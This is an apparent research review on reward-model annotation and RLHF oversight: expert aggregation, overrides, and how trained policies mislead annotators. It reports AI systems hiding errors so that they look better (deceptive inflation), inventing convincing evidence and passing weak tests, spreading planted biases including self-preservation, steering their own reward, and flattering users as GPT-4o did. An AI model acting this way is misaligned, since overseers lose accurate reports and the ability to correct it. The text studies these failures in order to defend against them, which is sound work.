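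### Why experts should answer before they talk

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors average b, the bias they share, and vary around it with standard deviation σ. The errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Adding experts reduces the second term but not the first. It also stops helping much when the experts' errors are correlated, because the second term can't fall below ρσ². The table shows the result for b = 3 and σ = 10.

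| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 10 | 19 | 54 | 91 |
| 100 | 10 | 49 | 89 |

The middle column is probably the most realistic. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) measured where the true value fell within each expert's distribution and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts across 40 panels. This is a reasonable guide to the ρ in the formula, though not exactly the same quantity. Experts in one field have similar training and read the same papers, so their errors are related even before they talk to each other. At a correlation of 0.39, ten experts are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three.

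If the first speaker in a meeting names a figure and the others drift towards it, the correlation between their errors (ρ) rises. With ten experts, raising ρ from 0.39 to 0.8 increases the error from 54 to 91. But discussion can also correct misunderstandings, which reduces the spread of individual errors (σ). If σ fell from 10 to 7 while ρ rose to 0.8, the error would be 49, slightly lower than the 54 without discussion. Asking for private estimates first preserves whatever independence the experts have and lets the analyst see how much the discussion changed their estimates.

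Hanea and colleagues found that most participants who changed their estimates after an IDEA discussion moved closer to the truth. The study had no control group that answered twice without a discussion, so reconsidering alone could explain some of the improvement. People who commented more and shared more sources also tended to be more accurate, but this may be because better forecasters have more to say. Participants became more confident after the discussion, but the more confident ones weren't reliably more accurate.

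Requiring agreement is riskier than allowing discussion. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes a pilot study in which the group reached a mathematically impossible consensus. It estimated that it would take longer for half the patients to heal than for 70% of them.

The formula also assumes that errors have a finite spread, which may not hold when experts can name any number. Cooke and colleagues asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The experts' best estimates averaged 533, but the actual number was 200. Combining the experts' full probability distributions gave medians close to 200. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke found that larger panels didn't have smaller percentage errors, because a few enormous errors dominated the averages.

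Annotation teams could follow the order of steps in IDEA by having annotators label a hard case alone, discuss it, and then label it again privately. Annotators who discuss a case before labelling it may agree more but share the same mistake. Keeping both sets of labels also lets the developer see which labels changed after the discussion.

### Experts against formulas

Elicitation protocols restrict how experts' answers are combined. Researchers have also studied whether experts should combine the evidence themselves at all. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in almost every study. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies and found rules about 10% more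 accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. In many others, they did about equally well.

Inconsistency is one reason that experts tend to be less accurate than rules. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, while executives had expected about 10%. A rule always gives the same answer to the same facts. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that even a simple formula fitted to a clinician's own past judgments tended to be more accurate than the clinician, because it kept the clinician's general approach and dropped the inconsistency.

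Like Goldberg's formula, a reward model can smooth out an annotator's lapses, but it will reproduce any bias that runs through the labels.

Structure can improve expert judgment without eliminating it. In a structured interview, interviewers ask set questions and rate each quality separately on a defined scale. Kahneman and colleagues report that structured interviews identify the better of two job candidates 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% for unstructured interviews. They recommend keeping the overall judgment but delaying it until the separate ratings are complete. Kahneman had tried this with Israeli army recruits in the 1950s. Interviewers scored six traits separately and then gave an intuitive overall rating. That rating predicted performance about as well as the total of the six scores, and both did much better than the army's earlier unstructured interviews.

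This suggests that annotators should record accuracy, completeness and tone separately before choosing an overall winner. The overall choice is still useful because it can reflect something the separate questions left out, and expert-written rubrics often leave things out.

### When experts may override the rule

Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema tonight, when an expert knows that the person has just broken a leg. The expert should clearly overrule the formula here, but the question is whether experts can recognise such cases.

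Suppose a rule is right 80% of the time and an expert overrides it in one case in ten. If the rule would have been right in 50% of those cases and the expert is right in 70%, overall accuracy rises by two points. If the rule would have been right in 75% and the expert is right in 55%, accuracy falls by two points. So an expert who is less accurate than the rule on average can still improve on it, but only if the expert is more accurate than the rule in the cases they override.

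Many experts make worse decisions when they override a test or an algorithm. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for job applicants. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often passed over higher-scoring applicants for lower-scoring ones ended up with hires who left sooner. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and banning all overrides would have lost that improvement.

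The size and direction of an expert's change also matter. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust the forecasts produced by software. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, presumably because staff had a specific reason for them, such as a promotion that wasn't in the software's data. Small ones often made the forecast worse, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

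Overrides can also help indirectly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. They made better forecasts as a result, because people who couldn't adjust the model often ignored it.

A developer could let annotators overrule a rubric or a reward model's score if they give a specific reason, such as that the response cites a source that doesn't exist. The developer would keep both the original score and the override, and specialists could check a sample of the overrides. Annotators whose overrides the specialists usually agree with would get more freedom, and recurring reasons would become new criteria.

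### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this evidence comes from questions where the truth eventually became known. Developers can give reward annotators some questions like that by planting errors in otherwise good answers, or by using code that a program can test. Annotators may also judge thousands of comparisons, so they can answer far more test questions than an expert panel. By a standard calculation, each annotator would need to answer about 290 test questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time.

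These questions may also test the wrong skill, which is a harder problem. Hemming and colleagues advise that test questions should draw on the same knowledge as the real ones. Someone who spots every planted error in a legal answer may be a poor judge of whether it would comfort a frightened client. If the developer weighted annotators by how well they spotted planted errors, the reward for tact would depend mostly on people chosen for a different skill. Weighting them by agreement with the majority wouldn't solve this, because it would penalise an annotator who was the only one to notice an invented court ruling. And where people disagree because their values differ, there is no correct answer to score them against.

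The form of the judgment also differs. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* points out that the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of continuous quantities, not the probabilities of events, and a choice between two responses is more like an event. Developers who use language models as judges can at least run large tests cheaply. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), Cooke-style weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and their advantage was clearest when the group included unreliable models.

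Overconfidence could be especially harmful if annotators report how sure they are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 95% chance that A is better corresponds to a gap of 2.9 points between the scores, while a 70% chance corresponds to 0.85. If an annotator says 95% but is right 70% of the time, training on the stated confidence would make the gap more than three times too large. Most experts judge their own uncertainty badly, so developers should check stated confidence against known answers before training on it.

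For questions without an answer key, a slower, better-informed judgment is probably the best available reference. A developer could give a few specialists several hours and whatever tools they need to judge a random sample of comparisons. Each would record a verdict before discussing it with the others. The developer could then measure how often annotators working at normal speed reach the same verdicts, and on which kinds of question they differ. This would reveal errors caused by haste or missing information, but not errors the specialists share.

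Shared errors are also more dangerous in a reward than in an ordinary forecast, because a policy can learn to exploit them. Hiring more annotators per comparison does little to reduce them. At a correlation of 0.39, averaging three annotators' judgments removes 41% of the σ² part of the error and averaging ten removes 55%, but neither reduces the bias. After the first few annotators, the money is probably better spent on giving them time and tools to investigate.

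## Does more control protect annotators from a model that learns to please them?

Annotators need time and tools because training pushes a policy toward whatever flaws they overlook. A policy trained on their approval can raise its score by doing the task better or by making poor work look better, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. In an early example, a simulated robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the remedy, which was to add thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

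A freer way to respond would not have helped these evaluators, because they needed to see more. Someone who believes the hand is holding the object will write an approving comment or give a score of nine out of ten, and the policy will learn the same trick.

### Judging from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of such cases. The annotator sees only some evidence of what the policy did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares two pieces of behaviour by their expected value under that belief. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF then learns how good the behaviour looks to the annotator. If G is the true value of some behaviour and G_obs the value the annotator expects after seeing the evidence, the overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs).

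In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the annotator reads only a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure that the assistant reports is worth −5, and a failure that it hides is worth −7, because the user then relies on something broken. Half of all attempts succeed, and not trying is worth 0. A hidden failure leaves no trace in the log, so it looks the same as not trying. If the annotator thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, they will value an empty log at 0.2 × −7, or −1.4.

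| What the assistant does | True average value | Value as it looks to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.4 |

RLHF would train this assistant to hide its errors, which is the worst of the three options. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Under their definition, which doesn't require intent, a policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the annotator.

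A more suspicious annotator would avoid this failure. If the annotator thought that a silent log concealed a failure more than 5/7 of the time, silence would look worse than a reported error, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. But suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant installs another package, always succeeds, and by default logs nothing. It can also produce a long log that proves the installation worked but annoys the user enough to lose 2 points of value. An annotator who thinks a silent log means success only half the time will value it at 3, and will prefer the long log, which is worth 4. The assistant learns to give up 2 points of real value to avoid being underrated.

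Lang and colleagues use the term "overjustification" for when a policy lowers the underestimation error but is actually worse than the reference policy. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem compares the policy that looks best to the annotator with the one that is best. If neither policy is best by the other standard, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence, that annotators choose in the way described, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy that looks best. Real annotators are less orderly than this, but the researchers don't expect that to help. The theorem doesn't establish the size of the loss, which could be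 small in some settings.

### Seeing more or saying more

Inspection addresses the problem directly, because an annotator who can run the software can tell a hidden failure from a decision not to try. Knowing how the policy usually behaves can also help. Lang and colleagues note that if annotators knew exactly what the policy did and reasoned perfectly, appearances would match the truth on average. In the example, an annotator who knew that the assistant always tries and always hides errors would value a silent log at −7.

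A richer form of response protects annotators much less. Lang and colleagues asked how much a learner could infer from unlimited comparisons if it were also given exactly what annotators believed when they saw each piece of evidence. For the long log, it could recover the true values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. With hidden errors it couldn't, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose the annotator thinks the two settings are equally likely and values the log at 6. A successful installation could then be worth 6 under either setting, or 0 if the assistant was set to show errors and 12 if it was set to hide them. A learner that inferred the second pair of values would train the assistant to hide errors, even though it had interpreted the annotator correctly.

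Lang and colleagues tested ordinary RLHF and a learner that knew the annotator's beliefs on four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The other learner found the best policy in three and failed in the remaining one because of this ambiguity. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the annotator's beliefs, which may differ between annotators.

These results are about comparisons, but ratings should have the same weakness, since a rating of the log would also reflect only the average of 6. A written comment that states a rule, such as "never hide errors", can do more because it separates the two outcomes, but somebody would still have to see whether the assistant had followed the rule.

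### Checks that the policy learns to pass

Inspection protects annotators only from errors that their checks can catch. In an early test of this with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. People then judged answers from before and after training without being told which were which. Thirty-five people judged answers to the passage questions, with three minutes and a copy of the passage for each question. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

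| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. On the passage questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

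The programming result matters most here because the students could read the code and write their own tests, yet they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs. In a pilot, people wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, nearly all of them simple. The researchers imitated this habit in training by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed every test, and the programs were also harder to read, so students had to rely on testing even more. Students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

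Suppose a wrong program fails on 5% of possible inputs. Three randomly chosen tests would expose it 14% of the time, and 34 tests, the average number in the benchmark's answer key, would expose it 83% of the time. But three simple tests may never expose it if the failures all involve complicated inputs, and a policy rewarded for passing simple tests gets no extra reward for fixing those failures. Annotators therefore need checks that the policy can't predict, as well as permission to run them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

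Giving annotators plenty of time didn't solve the problem either. The people whose judgments produced the first row of the table had no time limit, yet the policy trained on those judgments became much better at getting wrong answers accepted. We can't infer much about current systems from the exact percentages, because the models were tiny by today's standards and the programming reward only imitated human testing. But the experiment is still good evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to find.

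### Flaws that come with the better answer

Annotators can also reinforce a visible flaw if the better answer in each pair always has it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested how far this can go. They trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained a certain common phrase, about half of its answers were good and kept mentioning "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. They then put the model through ordinary RLHF. It wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair.

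Only the winner contained the keyword in 41% of the pairs, and only the loser did in 0.1%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with the keyword higher 77% of the time. After RLHF, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" had risen from 19% to nearly 100%. Human labellers produced much the same pattern as GPT-4.1, with the keyword only in the winner in 36% of pairs and only in the loser in 1.3%.

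Under best-of-n sampling, the same thing happened with nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and a tendency towards self-preservation. Even when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33%, but the frequency didn't rise when those answers were no better.

More control over the form of the response would help with part of this. An annotator who deletes the irrelevant mentions of "AI" from a good answer creates the kind of pair the reward model lacks, one that differs only in the keyword. But even an accurate reward model isn't enough. Hahm and colleagues scored the answers with four outside reward models, all of which preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. Selecting the highest-scoring answers still made the keyword more common, because the policy's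 good answers were the ones that contained it. Annotators who can only choose among the policy's answers face the same problem. They would need to add good answers of their own and have the developer train the policy on them, which Hahm and colleagues didn't test.

Repeating the process with new comparisons worked slowly. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. By the fifth round the reward model had largely stopped encouraging it, but answers also improved more slowly. Reward models designed to resist reward hacking had a similar tradeoff. With two of them, the keyword appeared in only 59% and 67% of answers, but much of the improvement in quality was lost. With a third, the improvement remained, but the keyword reached 100% of answers.

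The experiment shows that a policy can shape its own reward without any incentive to do so, simply because annotators judge what it produces. Hahm and colleagues built in the link between quality and the flaw, so they leave open how often such links arise in ordinary training.

### Can the policy steer what it is taught?

The policy might influence annotators, which is an argument against giving them some kinds of control. A long, open conversation gives an annotator more chances to catch a mistake, but also gives the policy more chances to influence the annotator. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent can steer the process by which it learns its reward function.

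They imagine a child who decides on a career by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. Suppose the child would get a reward of 10 after being told to become a banker and 1 after being told to become a doctor. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who wants the largest reward will ask the mother, and so will choose a goal while appearing to learn one. The child would ask her even if doing so lowered the reward by 1 whichever career followed, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

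Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn. They call it uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts the agent can discover but not alter. For a child who learns a reward function by asking either parent, the process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because either one would reveal the same fact.

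Some processes fall between the two. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the agent can't make "banker" more likely by choosing which parent to ask, but it can still choose a bad source. In a simulation where the mother's answer counted as correct, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard. In another simulation, where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking because it gave equal weight to both careers until it asked, which let it collect half the banker's reward.

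Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will "almost certainly be riggable", which bears directly on letting annotators see the effect of their feedback and revise it. One solution they discuss is to define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still influence people, but gains nothing by it. But people also lose the chance to learn from what the agent does, which matters because Shankar's developers discovered some of their criteria only by looking at outputs.

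An agent has an incentive to steer its annotators only if it is trained to maximize the reward it will eventually be given and can affect what that reward will be. In ordinary RLHF, the developer usually holds the reward model fixed while the policy trains, so the policy gets no reward for influencing the annotators who will label the next round. The risk grows when a system converses with the people judging it and updates continually on their reactions. Developers can limit this risk and still let annotators revise their criteria if the revisions happen between training rounds and use examples that the current policy didn't select.

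### How far can a conversation move someone?

Whether influence matters in practice depends on how persuasive models are, and two large experiments from 2026 seem at first to disagree. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a political issue by text with a person or a language model trying to change their mind. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models shifted people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. In a separate test where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

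Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied ordinary use instead. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, and for eight weeks some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. That version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. Users chose the topics, and 40% of those with the persuasive version never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy.

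Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Most of them saw only a few brief mentions, whereas the open conversation was entirely about the policy.

Annotators are usually closer to the second situation. A developer pays them to examine a particular answer, so they can't avoid the subject, and in an open chat the policy can defend its answer at length. In another test, closer to an annotation task, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who uses a chatbot for their own purposes and occasionally clicks a button is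 less exposed to arguments on any one subject.

Neither experiment measured judgments of a model's answers, and both used models instructed to persuade. Persuasion can also be helpful, as when a policy correctly explains why an annotator's objection is mistaken. Worryingly, though, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. People who heard less accurate claims felt they had learned just as much as people who heard more accurate ones.

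The results also suggest ways to protect annotators. The models' advantage seemed to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message, and when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to human message length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Developers could therefore limit how much a policy can write in its own defence. They could also have annotators record a judgment before and after talking to the policy, much as IDEA asks experts for private estimates before and after a discussion. A second annotator could then check whether a fact or mere insistence had caused any change of mind.

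The effect wears off too slowly to protect the reward. In the political conversations, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but an annotator gives a label within minutes.

### Users who decide when to react

Users of deployed chatbots have more freedom than most paid annotators, including the choice of when to react. OpenAI used their reactions in an update to GPT-4o, which it released on April 24 and 25, 2025 and began withdrawing on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

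OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users click according to how an answer feels at the time, and those who acted on bad advice would rarely go back to change their rating.

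OpenAI's expert testers, who had a different kind of freedom, came closer to catching the problem. They had talked to the model without a fixed script before the release, and some of them said it felt slightly off, though they couldn't say exactly why. No evaluation was measuring flattery. The company released the model anyway because a small group of users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' vague objection contained information that the clicks didn't, which supports letting annotators report concerns that fit no category.

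Meta reached a similar view of clicks after a longer trial. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for social conversations with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and concluded that such predictions were unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning. They give four reasons:

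- Users often ignored a clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups came at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as image generation and romantic role-play, so the predictor could score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.
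- The predictor responded to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation instead of to the latest reply.

Selection bias explains the first two reasons, and a policy in training would learn to exploit both. It could raise its score by not asking questions or by wishing everybody a good night. Nie and colleagues therefore took their main reward from trained annotators and used the click predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies when selecting training examples.

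Trained annotators didn't make the reward safe to optimise without limit. Meta's twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. When Meta released it, a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Even the successful versions show only that engagement rose, which isn't the intended reward either, because a model that users found hard to put down would also score well.

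Some of the project's annotators judged replies in finished conversations, while others chatted with the character themselves and judged each reply as it came. The latest reward model predicted 74.6% of the choices in finished conversations but only 65.0% in live ones. Live annotators may have been reacting to things the transcript doesn't capture, or they may have faced closer choices. When Nie and colleagues used live chats to compare two versions before launch, they continued each conversation from a randomly chosen reply, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. This took a little control away from the annotator and stopped either version from gaining an advantage by steering the conversation.

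### An AI assistant for the annotator

If annotators can't check enough by themselves, another model could help by running tests, looking up citations or listing suspected errors. This gives annotators more power to inspect, and it suits the problem Wen's students had, because a program can try far more inputs than a person can in ten minutes. Wen and colleagues list several forms of assistance, including automatic test cases, written critiques and debates between models, but they note that most studies of these methods hadn't tried them on subtle, misleading errors.

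Recent results show that AI assistance has its own biases. Hahm and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 rewarded the flaw built into their policy about as readily as people did, so asking it for a second opinion wouldn't have exposed the flaw. The AI judges in the studies by Mahmoud and Don-Yehiya also had blind spots. People don't reliably make up for these, since Beck's participants missed most of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

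A narrower kind of help, showing annotators which prompts to check, looks more promising. Hahm and colleagues wrote a test for prompts on which a policy's answers fall into two distinct groups, one scoring higher than the other. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the one the researchers had used to trigger the behaviour. The test had a false positive rate of 56% at picking out individual affected prompts, so it isn't reliable enough to use alone. But annotators could read the two groups of answers to each flagged prompt and decide whether the difference matters.

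Assistants that give annotators arguments are riskier than assistants that show them evidence. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. An assistant that gives 30 reasons to reject an answer may therefore persuade an annotator who can't tell how many of them are true. A failing test or the relevant passage from a source is safer because the annotator can verify it without trusting the assistant. The policy could also report what it did, but Lang and colleagues note that getting a model to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem.

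Suppose a batch of answers contains 1,000 factual claims, of which 50 are wrong, and an assistant flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. It raises 135 flags, of which 40 are correct. Checking 135 claims instead of 1,000 saves a lot of work, but annotators must actually check them, because accepting every flag would penalise 95 true claims. The assistant also misses ten wrong claims. If annotators stop looking at unflagged claims, they will approve all ten, which encourages the model to make more like them.

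Annotators can guard against this by also checking a random sample of the claims that the assistant didn't flag. At first, only about 1.2% of those claims are wrong, so a sample of 50 has a 44% chance of including at least one. If training raises the share to 10%, the chance is over 99%. The sample has to be random because a policy could learn to satisfy annotators who always checked the same kinds of claim. Annotators also have to be able to verify the claims without relying on the assistant.

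## Can people use control over feedback to steer the reward?

People can exploit a feedback process, just as a policy can. An annotator may want the model to favour their own views, or may want to get paid without doing the work. Whoever assigns the tasks may also want a particular result.

### Exaggeration

Suppose three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and their true ratings are 6, 7 and 3. The average is 5.3. If the third person wants a lower score, they can report 0, and the average falls to 4.3. The median is 6 in both cases. The third person could move it only by reporting more than 6, which would raise it.

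Annotators who only compare responses have no score to exaggerate, but they can still gain by lying. In the earlier example of pooled comparisons, 60% of annotators ranked three responses A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. B won with an average win rate of 70%, against 60% for A. The annotators who prefer A can change this without lying about A, by claiming that C is better than B. If just over a third of them do so, B's average drops below 60% and A wins.

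*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) tested ways to manipulate a public leaderboard that ranks language models using the Bradley–Terry formula, based on about 100,000 of its votes. Choosing the votes, the prompts or the competing models could each raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places out of 55, and combining these methods could raise it by up to 45. Less than 2% of the votes was enough to raise a model by two or three places. Choosing prompts can raise a model without any false votes, because models differ in what they do well. A leaderboard isn't a reward model, but annotators who write their own prompts have the same opportunity to steer the result.

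### Do people really do this?

People change their feedback when they know how a system learns from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. Those told that the system mainly learned from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly learned from listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too many similar ones.

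People sometimes steer the reward for unselfish reasons. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people accepted or rejected offers to split a sum of money. Across five studies, those who knew their choices would train an AI changed how they chose in order to teach it to make fair offers, even when they wouldn't benefit. They continued to choose this way in a later session, when their choices no longer trained an AI. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants tended to reject unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more both immediately and later. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than calculation.

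When a model serves only one person, adapting feedback in this way is close to teaching, and it may bring the reward nearer to what that person wants. It becomes a problem when many people share a model and each tries to teach it something different. The theory of strategic feedback assumes that annotators calculate perfectly how to do this, so it probably overstates how well most of them would manipulate a reward.

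### What it costs to make honesty the best policy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that someone can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. In one example, which could describe two people judging a chatbot, one annotator cares only about detail and the other only about warmth.

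| | Detail | Warmth | Total value to both | Total if the first annotator lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, A wins. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. They then appear to value A at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so B wins. The first annotator's actual value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second annotator gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one of the two methods, a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all of the policy's value in the worst case.

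Preventing this completely can also greatly reduce the total value achieved. They prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, no more than 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof draws on a classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. If the rule follows one of ten annotators and the other nine want the opposite, those nine lose. A group of annotators who mostly agree would lose much less.

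Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding assumptions. Their method fits a separate reward to each annotator, takes the median weight on each feature of a response, and chooses the policy that does best on a cautious estimate. They assume a policy can produce any combination of features within fixed limits, which is doubtful for text because a more complete answer is usually less concise. Under their assumptions, annotators gain less from lying as each one judges more comparisons, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

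However, the method needs a lot of data. The guaranteed upper bound on its loss includes a term proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, d is the number of features, and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. If the number of annotators doubles, each must judge four times as many comparisons to keep this term the same, so the total number of comparisons is eight times as large.

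Another approach is to record only which option each person prefers and settle every choice by a vote. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this is strategyproof if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. People gain nothing by exaggerating because the system ignores how strongly they feel. But ignoring this can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, such as the students who needed to hear about Pell Grants. They also prove that when a rule in effect follows a randomly chosen annotator on each question, the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because the extreme pattern used in the proof didn't occur.

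Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF approaches such a rule when annotators make no random errors. Their result is for a model that chooses between two options at a time, with probabilities that broadly reflect the votes. This is consistent with the example in which A's supporters gained by lying about B and C, because the policy there always produces the highest-scoring response, so a small change in the ranking can change everything it does.

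### Deliberate sabotage

Incentives for honesty don't help against people who want the model to be bad. Data poisoning means deliberately supplying false training data to damage or redirect a model. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor who had worked for various AI companies described something like this to the journalist Joseph Cox, admitting to choosing responses at random or purposely picking the worst. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating responses too.

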